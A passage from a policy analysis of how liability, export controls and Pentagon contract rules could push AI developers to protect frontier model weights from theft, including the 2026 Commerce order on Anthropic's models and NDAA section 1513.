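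Both values in the table are probably too high. A single theft does $90 billion of harm to others, which is more than 11 years of the developer's profit. If a judgment above $30 billion would bankrupt the developer, it has no reason to care about harm beyond that amount, and the $0.45 billion falls to $0.15 billion. Liability is still somewhat useful, because a company's lawyers will ask questions about security that managers might otherwise put off.

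### What a fine is worth compared with binding every rival

Suppose a regulator makes SL4 compulsory and can fine the invented developer 3% of its turnover, or $600 million. If the regulator detects every failure and each detected failure has a 10% chance of leading to the fine, the expected fine is $60 million a year. If it detects only half of failures, the expected fine falls to $30 million. The incentive gap for a developer acting alone is $900 million, so even a fine it was certain to pay wouldn't persuade it to upgrade.

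Binding every rival removes the $0.5 billion of lost business and shrinks that gap to $0.4 billion, a reduction about eight times as large as the one from the threatened fine. A 3% fine can then work, because the developer will upgrade if it thinks the overall chance of paying is at least two in three ($0.4 billion ÷ $0.6 billion). A California Senate press release makes a similar case for SB 53, describing it as writing voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". But SB 53 lets each company choose its own level of security, so it does little to equalize costs.

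The law removes the developer's expected loss of $0.5 billion in business only if the developer believes its rivals will comply. The regulator should therefore give all companies the same deadline and publish which ones have passed inspection.

Companies also obey many laws that would be cheaper to break. Directors don't want to explain a violation to investors, and customers' contracts often require the supplier to follow the law. These pressures may close part of the remaining gap, but they depend on a clear duty, because a company that decides for itself what "adequate" means can sincerely believe it already complies.

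Restricting sales could be more effective than a fine. Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission could restrict a model's availability in extreme cases, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Suppose the invented developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and makes $1.6 billion a year in profit there. A 25% chance of losing that profit for a year would be an expected loss of $0.4 billion, enough to close the gap when rivals have to upgrade too. But the Commission may hesitate to use this power against American companies because Trump has accused the EU of targeting them.

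### When rivals are outside the law's reach

The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer models there. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the August requests went to companies in the US, Europe and Asia. A Chinese developer that stays out of the EU can still compete for customers elsewhere without meeting the duty. The three state laws put their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require more legislation.

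If f is the share of the lost business that goes to rivals outside the law, then:

incentive gap = $0.4 billion + f × $0.5 billion

The gap equals the $0.6 billion fine when uncovered rivals take 40%. If they take more, a 3% fine can't close the gap even if the developer is certain to pay it.

Developers of open-weight models would avoid the cost of securing weights even under a worldwide law. If strict security made closed models slower or more expensive, customers could switch to open-weight models, which limits how much closed developers can charge for security that doesn't directly benefit their customers.

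A developer can also leave a market rather than comply. SL4 would cost the hypothetical developer $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion a year, net of its own benefit, so it would leave only a market where it earned less than that. It earns $1.6 billion in the EU, so the EU could insist on SL4. Illinois, with about 4% of the American population, probably couldn't do so alone, but a federal duty would cover a market that no American developer could afford to leave.

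## Export controls on model weights

US federal law does not require developers to secure model weights, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can already require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad and attach conditions to that licence. In January 2025, BIS issued its first rule applying this power to model weights, but it never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Between those dates, Commerce used export law to bar foreigners from accessing two of Anthropic's models. The order took both models offline worldwide but did almost nothing to protect their weights.

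### How export law can change security practice

BIS has some influence over how model weights are secured because permission to export them is worth money to developers. Some foreign customers want a model to run in their own country, for faster responses or because local law restricts where their data can go. To serve them, a developer has to put a copy of the weights in a foreign data centre, which is an export. BIS can make its permission depend on how well that data centre protects the copy.

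Export law also applies inside the United States. If a company in California gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If weights were controlled, the developer would need a licence before the engineer could work on them directly. It would also have to know exactly who can access its weights and keep everyone else out, which is already a large part of good security.

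Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges as penalties. An executive may worry more about prison than about a fine the company would pay.

Export controls don't deter foreign intelligence services, which don't apply for licences and whose officers already violate American law when they break into a company. The controls can protect weights only by changing what the developer does, such as where it keeps copies and who can access them. A developer that kept all its weights in the United States and let only Americans access them would need no licence, even if its security were poor.

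### What the AI Diffusion Rule covered

The January 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips, but it also added an entry to the government's list of controlled items, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS worried that such models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, according to the preamble in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

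The new entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, including later training such as fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that BIS thought no existing model had reached that threshold, but expected the most advanced models to reach it soon. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models made by training a published model further, with up to 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

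Another exemption let the threshold rise over time. BIS would not control a closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the capabilities of the best published model. For example, if matching that model took 6 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled, even though it was well above the original threshold.

Exempting closed models that perform no better than downloadable ones is sensible up to a point, since nobody needs to steal what they can download. But BIS planned to compare models on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which can hide a dangerous strength in one area. A closed model could be far better at hacking than any downloadable model but only about equal to the best of them overall, and its weights would probably have been exempt.

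Exporters needed a licence to send the remaining weights to any country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text, lists 18 favoured places outside the United States. Twelve are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS would normally refuse the licence if the recipient or its parent company was based anywhere else, including Poland, Portugal and Israel.

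The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States, if their developer had trained them on chips subject to American export law. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out that a Chinese company would have needed an American licence to transfer such weights to another Chinese company inside China. BIS would probably have struggled to enforce that requirement.

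### The exceptions and their security conditions

Two exceptions mattered for security. The first let permanent employees of any nationality work on controlled weights without a deemed-export licence, provided their employer was American or from one of the 18 favoured places. BIS thus gave up its main way of influencing security inside a developer's American offices, presumably because enforcing the requirement would have disrupted research.

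The second exception let the same companies store weights abroad without a licence, provided the data centre met certain security conditions and was not in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. An American cloud company could have hosted a controlled model in Brazil, but a Brazilian company would probably have been refused a licence to do so.

The conditions were detailed:

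| Area | What the data centre had to do |
|---|---|
| General security | Meet the US government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services, plus nine further controls from NIST SP 800-53 |
| Checking | Get an accredited outside assessor to certify compliance every year |
| Building | Have no windows in the server core, and either patrol around the clock or respond to perimeter alarms within 15 minutes |
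| Machines | Keep weights on dedicated devices that hold no other organisation's data |
| Outgoing data | Review every interface that could expose weights, and cap its output at what its legitimate use needs |
| Staff | Vet everyone with unescorted access, exclude former employees of the Chinese government or military, and run an insider-threat programme |

As a further safeguard to the cap on outgoing data, if an interface was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the data centre could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API, which lets customers' software send questions to a model. For two terabytes of weights, the threshold would be about one megabit per second.

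These conditions look closest to RAND's SL3. They would have reduced the risk from criminals and careless insiders, but they didn't require the purpose-built hardware or stronger isolation that RAND recommends for defending against states. They are still the most specific rules on weight security that the US government has published in a regulation, and officials could reuse much of the wording, especially on outgoing data.

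The bigger weakness is that the conditions applied only abroad. An attacker needs only one copy, so a developer could have complied in Brazil and still had the same weights stolen from a poorly protected server in Virginia.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the security conditions. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. No developer had to secure a foreign site under the rule, so nobody knows whether the conditions would have worked.

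Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the rule's formal rescission to 19 November 2026, 18 months after the May announcement that many accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, treat as the repeal. A new rule on chips took effect that day and removed ECCN 4E091, the control on weights trained abroad, the storage exception and the approval scheme for foreign data centres.

BIS has not replaced them with anything that specifically covers weights. It can still write to an individual company to require a licence, as it did with Anthropic, but no export rule currently specifies how a developer planning a foreign data centre must protect the weights there.

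### Using chip exports to secure foreign data centres

Chip exports give the government more lasting leverage over a foreign data centre than weight exports do, because the operator keeps needing new chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, an operator could apply for approved status for a data centre and then receive chips without needing a licence for each shipment. In return, the operator had to accept the security conditions above, keep advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment out of its supply chain, report its chips twice a year and let BIS inspect its records. BIS could withdraw the status if the operator broke these conditions.

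This approach reaches data centre operators because they want the chips. A rule on weights might miss them because developers own the weights, even though the operators hire the guards and control the cables.

Commerce still attaches security conditions to some chip exports. Under rules it set in January 2026 for selling certain advanced chips to China, the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. The law firm Pillsbury says the requirements also cover physical security. The conditions are meant to control who uses the chips, and any protection for an American developer's weights is incidental.

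The November 2026 rule has a similar purpose. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of computing power on BIS's scale of processing performance. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. If the data centre can't or won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

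BIS also claims authority over chips after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, it needs authorisation for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS could protect weights in the same way, by requiring any foreign data centre that hosts a closed frontier model to meet the old storage conditions and treating a failure to do so as a forbidden use of the chips. Officials can suggest this to BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

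The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously told companies that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority. Congress hasn't passed the bill. BIS could probably defend a condition on how a buyer guards its building more easily than one on whom the buyer serves, because it has long attached terms to the export of physical goods.

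### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, a more capable model with more restricted access. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for companies and the government to work together on the release of frontier models.

RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined. RedState is a partisan outlet, and its article draws partly on NBC News. Another American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards that could let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

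On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

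Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reasoning. The company said it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The official quoted by RedState gave a different reason for the order, saying the models had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take several weeks.

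On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Three days later, Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

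### Access to a model is not possession of its weights

The order concerned what users might do with the models. Fable 5's users never receive its weights, and a spy who already had a copy could have kept using it throughout the shutdown. Only the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees was relevant to theft, because some of them may have worked on the weights directly. The ban was based on nationality, regardless of whether anyone had vetted them.

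Cutting off access to a model may make theft more attractive, because a state can no longer buy access or distill the model. Restricting access can still be justified, since an unsafe model could do a lot of damage in the hands of ordinary criminals. But an official who restricts access for security reasons should strengthen the protection of the model's weights at the same time.

| Measure | What requires permission | What it does for weights | Status in December 2026 |
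|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Sending the most compute-intensive closed weights abroad | Sets security conditions at foreign sites | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Letter to Anthropic (June 2026) | Foreign nationals' use of two models | Almost nothing | Lifted after 18 days |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Advanced chips for data centres serving Chinese companies | Nothing directly | In force, open for comment |

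The law also treats access and weights differently. The Diffusion Rule expressly allowed approved data centres to offer access to models through an API. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as it transfers no technology or source code. Lutnick's letter departed from that position. It relied partly on a power to stop exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, but applied that power to all foreigners.

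Commerce could reply that distillation makes access almost as good as possession. Harvard Law Review argues that this would probably fail, by analogy with ordinary software. A company may give a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer the controlled source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model probably shouldn't create an export either.

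Harvard Law Review accepts that letting someone use the weights themselves probably counts as releasing technology. A new control on weights would therefore have a better chance in court than the June order. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it by using a holding category for items not yet on the control list. All developers would then know in advance which models the rule covers.

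### Voluntary review and "de facto" licensing

The process in the June executive order is voluntary, whereas licensing normally requires a company to get the government's permission before selling something. Conner (2026) still calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

In June, Anthropic reportedly refused a request to delay its models and received an export order three days after launch. OpenAI then agreed to a limited release, which it described as a short-term step towards wider availability. Another developer would reasonably conclude from this that it needs approval to release a model, even though no law requires it.

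The government has a good argument for acting quickly, since officials can't wait two years for Congress to design a licensing scheme if a new model can break into important systems. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants the process to be set out in law and based on technical facts. By mid-October, the administration still hadn't published the framework for its reviews. Conner notes that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers or whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

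Secrecy also makes the process much less useful for protecting weights. A developer won't spend $1.5 billion a year on SL4 to win an approval if it doesn't know that security counts towards the decision. The government could fix this by publishing a list of security conditions for each review.

A review just before release also comes too late to prevent theft during testing. When training starts, an official should ask for evidence that the weights are protected, then use the review to check that those protections are still in place.

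### The cost of exempting published weights

If closed weights need an export licence and published ones don't, a developer can avoid the rule by publishing the weights. The model would then be available to everyone, which is worse than a theft by one state.

Most leading developers are unlikely to publish their weights to qualify for the exemption. The hypothetical developer makes $8 billion a year in profit, mainly by selling access to models that nobody else has. It wouldn't sacrifice most of that profit to avoid an upgrade with a net cost of $0.9 billion. The exemption could matter more to a company that earns its money from something else, such as advertising, and was already undecided about publishing.

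Open-weight releases by other developers could matter more. Under the Diffusion Rule, each stronger open-weight model removed some closed models from the control. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a model that beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, and promised to publish its weights. One leaderboard wouldn't have settled whether the model was stronger under the rule, but a Chinese company could in effect have loosened an American security rule by publishing weights. A new version of the rule should keep controlling any closed model with a dangerous ability that open models lack, whatever its average score.

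### Foreign researchers

A strict deemed-export rule would hurt American developers, which employ many foreign nationals. Some researchers would leave or never come, and they might instead work for a developer in a country with weaker security.

The damage depends on how many people need licences. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are foreign nationals. It needs 400 licences if everyone can access the weights, but only 20 if it follows SL3 practice and limits access to 50 people, 20 of them foreign. The rule would give the developer a reason to restrict access, and most foreign staff could continue their work without licences.

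Nationality is a poor guide to who might steal the weights. A foreign service can bribe an American citizen or threaten a permanent resident's family, and a deemed-export rule covers neither. Vetting everyone who can reach them, perhaps with the government's help, would be a better safeguard. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for permanent employees therefore seems right, but a future version of the rule should make the exemption conditional on such vetting.

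### Allies and the "switch"

The June shutdown alarmed allied governments. At a G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned about an America that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to National Law Review. Foreign companies that had built products on Fable 5 had just lost access to it without notice. Chinese open-weight models were an obvious alternative because the US government cannot switch them off. By mid-2026, these models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. OpenRouter's users are not typical of all businesses, but their usage clearly shows that switching to these models is practical.

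If allies build their own frontier models, more companies will have weights to steal, many of them outside US jurisdiction. These companies might guard their weights well, but new developers usually have less money for security, and less experience with it, than established ones.

Most of the alarm was about losing access, so it is a weak argument against a rule on how to store weights. A French company would hardly object if its American supplier had to improve security at a data centre near Paris. It might object to needing US government permission for each copy, or to a list that favours France over Poland. US officials could reduce this problem by offering every ally the same terms and promising to set a deadline for fixing any security failure before stopping service.

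The industry's complaints about the 2025 rule mostly concerned chips. The head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said the controls could fragment supply chains and discourage foreigners from using American technology, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. A separate rule for weights would avoid much of that opposition.

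### Whether weights are protected speech

Developers could argue that model weights are information and that requiring a licence to export them is a form of censorship. The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing information, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that it protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That case concerned export restrictions on encryption software.

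The comparison is imperfect because people don't read model weights to learn what the author thinks. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might well protect that. No court appears to have settled the matter. The lawsuit against the June order raises a related argument, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". Harvard Law Review notes that the explicit protection for such materials is in the law on economic sanctions, which Commerce didn't use.

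The free-speech argument is much stronger against a ban on publishing weights than against a rule requiring developers to guard them. A developer that keeps its weights secret isn't trying to communicate them to anyone, so requiring it to store them on dedicated machines doesn't restrict its speech. The Diffusion Rule exempted intentional publication from all its data-centre conditions. An official who wants a rule to survive in court has good reason to keep that exemption, despite the incentive problem it creates.

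### What a licence is worth to the invented developer

Suppose the hypothetical developer earns $5 billion of its $20 billion in annual revenue from models hosted overseas, and a quarter of that $5 billion depends on an export licence. The other overseas customers would accept service from the United States. The licence then protects $1.25 billion in annual revenue, which yields $0.5 billion in profit at a 40% margin.

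If the developer is 90% likely to lose the licence when it skips SL4, its expected loss is $0.45 billion a year. This covers half of its $0.9 billion incentive gap when it upgrades alone. If all its rivals also have to upgrade, the gap is $0.4 billion and the expected loss just covers it, but only if the chance of detection is at least 80%. The audit and adversarial test described earlier had a combined chance of 58%, which would reduce the expected loss to $0.29 billion.

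Foreign competition could also overturn the result. If 90% of violations are detected, the licence is enough only if at most a tenth of the business lost to rivals goes to companies the rule doesn't cover. Customers who want local hosting are probably among the most likely to consider a Chinese open-weight model.

The developer could instead bring every copy home and give up the $0.5 billion, which for a developer acting alone is cheaper than the upgrade. This would improve security slightly, since a thief would have fewer sites to attack, but the copies at home would be no safer.

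A licence condition that covered only overseas sites might achieve more. Suppose those sites account for a quarter of the theft risk, and bringing them up to SL4 costs $0.4 billion a year. The upgrade would reduce the yearly chance of theft by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth $0.15 billion to the developer and $1.5 billion to society. The incentive gap is therefore only $0.25 billion, and the licence would close it if violations had a 50% chance of being detected. The benefit would be smaller if thieves turned to the American sites instead, which is quite likely for a state with time and money.

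Commerce could apply far more pressure by making all foreign access depend on weight security. If half of the developer's revenue came from foreign customers, it would have $4 billion a year in profit at stake, and even a 50% chance of detection would mean an expected loss of $2 billion a year. That is well above the cost of SL4 at home and abroad. But lawyers dispute whether Commerce has the power over access that this would require, and foreign customers would lose service because of a security failure they could neither see nor fix.

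## Security conditions in government contracts

The Commerce Department may lack the legal power to tie foreign sales to weight security, but the Pentagon can already refuse to buy a model if the developer guards the weights poorly. In December 2025, Congress passed a law that directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys and specifically mentions model weights. The certification scheme meant to include those requirements has since stalled.

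### How a buyer's conditions spread

A contract might require two people to approve any command that involves the weights. The developer could apply the rule only to servers that do Pentagon work, but would then need two sets of tools and staff who remember which set they are using. Applying the rule everywhere may be cheaper, in which case one customer's condition protects the whole company. In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), Crowell & Moring expect the Pentagon's requirements to spread in roughly this way, because the Pentagon buys so much that its terms may become the industry's standard.

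Security conditions in a government contract stop protecting a developer's other copies of a model when the developer can cheaply maintain a separate version for the government. Vetting and access rules still tend to reach the whole company, since the same engineers often work on every version. A requirement for a shielded building doesn't, because the developer can put one copy inside and leave the others where they were. Anthropic already has a government version of its model, called ClaudeGov. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped a claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment, which suggests that this version runs separately from the commercial service.

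Guarding only the government's copy of a model does little to prevent theft, because the commercial version may be almost identical and a thief can take that instead. With military radios, by contrast, guarding the hall where they are built protects their design even if the manufacturer builds civilian radios next door.

Suppose the hypothetical developer earns 3% of its $20 billion revenue from the Pentagon, which brings in $0.24 billion a year in profit. Guarding a separate government copy to SL4 costs $0.1 billion a year, and inspectors catch every violation. The developer has these choices:

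| Choice | Yearly cost, net of the developer's own benefit | Pentagon profit kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure a separate government copy | $0.1 billion | $0.24 billion | Gain of $0.14 billion |
| Secure every copy while rivals don't upgrade | $0.9 billion | $0.24 billion | Loss of $0.66 billion |
| Secure every copy while all rivals upgrade | $0.4 billion | $0.24 billion | Loss of $0.16 billion |
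| Decline the contract | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The developer builds a separate copy for the Pentagon if the contract allows it, and leaves the commercial copy at SL3. If the contract covers every copy, the developer gives up the Pentagon's business. Either way, the commercial weights are no safer. Pentagon sales would have to exceed about 11% of revenue for the contract to pay for the full upgrade, or 5% if all rivals upgraded too. These thresholds would rise to about 19% and 9% if inspectors had only the 58% chance of detection calculated earlier.

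Contract conditions work better for cheaper improvements. With a 58% chance of detection, the same contract creates an incentive worth about $0.14 billion a year. That would persuade a developer at SL2 to move to SL3 if the net cost were $0.1 billion. An official who can use only procurement should probably start with that upgrade.

The Pentagon can also prevent developers from using a separate copy to avoid the condition, by extending it to how they protected the weights during training. Because all versions of a model normally come from the same original training run, a developer with a poorly protected training cluster would have to secure it, train a second model or decline the contract.

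### What section 1513 requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the yearly defence authorisation act, orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI and then to make contractors follow it.

The framework covers any AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and the components used to develop and deploy it, including model weights, source code, data and "details of any methods and algorithms". Because it also protects algorithmic insights, it is much broader than a weights-only standard. Its duties apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under a Pentagon contract, which can include cloud companies.

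It isn't clear whether the Pentagon "acquires" a model when it only pays for access over the internet. If it doesn't, a developer could avoid the rules by selling access and keeping the files. It's also unclear which copies of the weights the definition covers. It includes the components involved in a system's development, which arguably means the training cluster and every copy of the weights. But another clause tells the Secretary to tailor requirements narrowly to the technology each company develops, stores or hosts, and a developer's lawyers would use it to argue that the rules cover only the government's copy. The Pentagon should settle both points explicitly. It can't use this section to protect a model that a developer keeps for internal use and never sells to the department, even if that model is the most dangerous one.

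Security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of someone stealing or tampering with the technology. This test is good because it counts harm to others that a developer leaves out of its own calculation. The first clause is narrower because it describes the framework's purpose as reducing risks to the department from using AI.

For the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the strongest attackers, the strictest requirements must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". These are the government computers that handle intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. Congress was clearly thinking of foreign intelligence services, but it didn't name a RAND level. Because the category ranges from routine military systems to top-secret networks, a drafter could justify either SL4 or SL5. Under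 the section, requirements should preferably suit all Pentagon software, with extra components for highly capable AI where necessary. The drafter will need them, because ordinary software has no equivalent of a cap designed to make copying terabytes of weights take two years.

The Secretary must weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. No public figures exist for that slowdown, so an official could use this clause to justify almost any level of protection. The relevant measure is the slowdown in research across the industry, not the business that one developer loses to American rivals. The section calls for a transparent comparison of competing requirements where feasible, and the Pentagon could provide one by publishing its estimates.

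To implement the framework, the Secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's contracting rules, "or take other similar action". The framework should build on NIST's security publications and on existing schemes such as CMMC, the Pentagon's certification programme for contractors. Drafters could also use the NSA's security guidance under section 6601.

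Crowell & Moring point out that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the requirements. The Pentagon must write a plan with timelines and milestones, but it chooses the dates. The only fixed deadline was 16 June 2026, for a progress update to the congressional defence committees. The section doesn't require anyone to publish the update, so an official who wants to know whether it arrived and what it contained should ask the committees.

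*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for AI used in national defence, and required a report by 31 August 2026 on gaps in the Pentagon's own practice. The policy must address model extraction and supply-chain attacks, but the section doesn't place duties directly on developers.

Older contract rules protect the government's information, such as sensitive Pentagon data that a contractor stores. Weights that a developer trained on its own data usually belong to the developer and fall outside those rules, so a company could comply fully and still leave its best model poorly protected.

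### Six years to build CMMC, and months to suspend it

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began with a provision in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon started phasing it into contracts only in late 2025. Implementation was largely on hold from 2022 through much of 2024 while officials finished the regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. If section 1513 takes as long, developers will face its requirements around the end of 2031.

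In CMMC's first phase, contractors assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, companies with sensitive government information were to have outside assessors check 110 controls. About 80,000 companies would have needed this outside assessment, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). The article also cites a 2025 report by CyberSheath, a compliance company, in which only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared. CyberSheath has an interest in showing that contractors need help, but even if the true share were several times higher, most contractors would still not have been fully prepared.

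The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026. It blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and said the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Dave Schroeder of the University of Wisconsin–Madison thought a more likely reason was that too few contractors would be ready in time. Over half of the more than 1,100 responses to a Pentagon consultation supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

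MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a 3 September memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from contracts. At a hearing in November, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment itself and any fixes. That is almost $40,000 per employee. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms by late October. The Department of War says self-assessments and the duty to protect government data remain in force.

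The approaching deadline may have improved security anyway, since many companies seem to have kept working towards certification after the requirement was paused. Most respondents to a Redspin survey had achieved certification or were continuing towards it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. However, Redspin sells assessments, and companies that answer its survey are probably keener on certification than average.

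Cost is a much weaker objection to strict rules for frontier developers. The $1.5 billion upgrade is 7.5% of the hypothetical developer's revenue, and only a few companies make such models. Section 1513 permits "other similar action," which may let the Pentagon write the strictest requirements into those companies' contracts without waiting for CMMC. The Pentagon could also have government inspectors audit the developers, as CMMC's third phase, planned for November 2027, would have done for contracts with the most sensitive data.

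### When a contractor certifies falsely

With outside assessments suspended, the False Claims Act is the main deterrent against false self-assessments. The government can recover up to three times its loss from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. An employee can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

In 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case over its cybersecurity. According to the Justice Department, the company had reported a security score of 104 out of a possible 110 to the Pentagon, and took almost a year to correct it after an outside consultant found that the true score was −142. The same year, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought one of Raytheon's businesses, settled a separate cybersecurity case for $8.4 million.

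Payments of this size wouldn't persuade the hypothetical developer to upgrade, since $8.4 million is only about 0.6% of the yearly cost of SL4. Its liability could be much larger, at $1.8 billion, or three times the $0.6 billion the Pentagon pays it each year. To recover that much, however, the government would have to show that it had received nothing of value. The reward for employees may be more useful, because employees know which systems a certificate leaves out and an inspector might not.

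The False Claims Act punishes dishonesty, so a developer that truthfully certifies SL3 is not liable under it for lacking SL4. The Act can help enforce SL4 only if the contract requires that level.

### Proposals before Congress

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would require developers that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report the theft of weights within 72 hours. The Secretary of Defense would decide which models count as frontier. New contracts would include a clause with this requirement, and the Pentagon would have 90 days after enactment to add the clause to existing contracts.

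The Senate bill's reporting duty is much stronger than the one in Illinois, where a developer must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The bill also covers attempted thefts and serious weaknesses that could allow a theft. The duty would apply to any model the contractor has developed, including models the Pentagon doesn't buy, so a developer couldn't avoid it by keeping a separate copy for the government.

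Each report would go to the NSA's AI Security Center and to Cyber Command, whose analysts could compare it with secret intelligence. The armed services committees would receive notice within seven days. But the reporting section does not set a penalty or require any particular level of security.

The reporting duty would place little burden on developers, but other parts of the Gillibrand bill are more contentious. They would prohibit most autonomous weapons and restrict the use of AI to analyse people in the United States. Senators who oppose those limits might accept the reporting duty if it were in a separate bill or in the next NDAA. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it.

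The NDAA for fiscal 2027 has the same deadline. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate hadn't taken up its own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). By mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If they fail, work on the bill will start again under Democratic committee leaders.

A House subcommittee's draft from May, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House Armed Services Committee), included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, though it might not cover a theft from a developer's own servers. The draft also proposed a framework for getting new models onto Pentagon platforms quickly. That process could be a convenient point to check weight security, but the emphasis on speed could also be a reason to skip the check. The draft's sections 1512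 and 1513 are unrelated to the 2025 sections with the same numbers.

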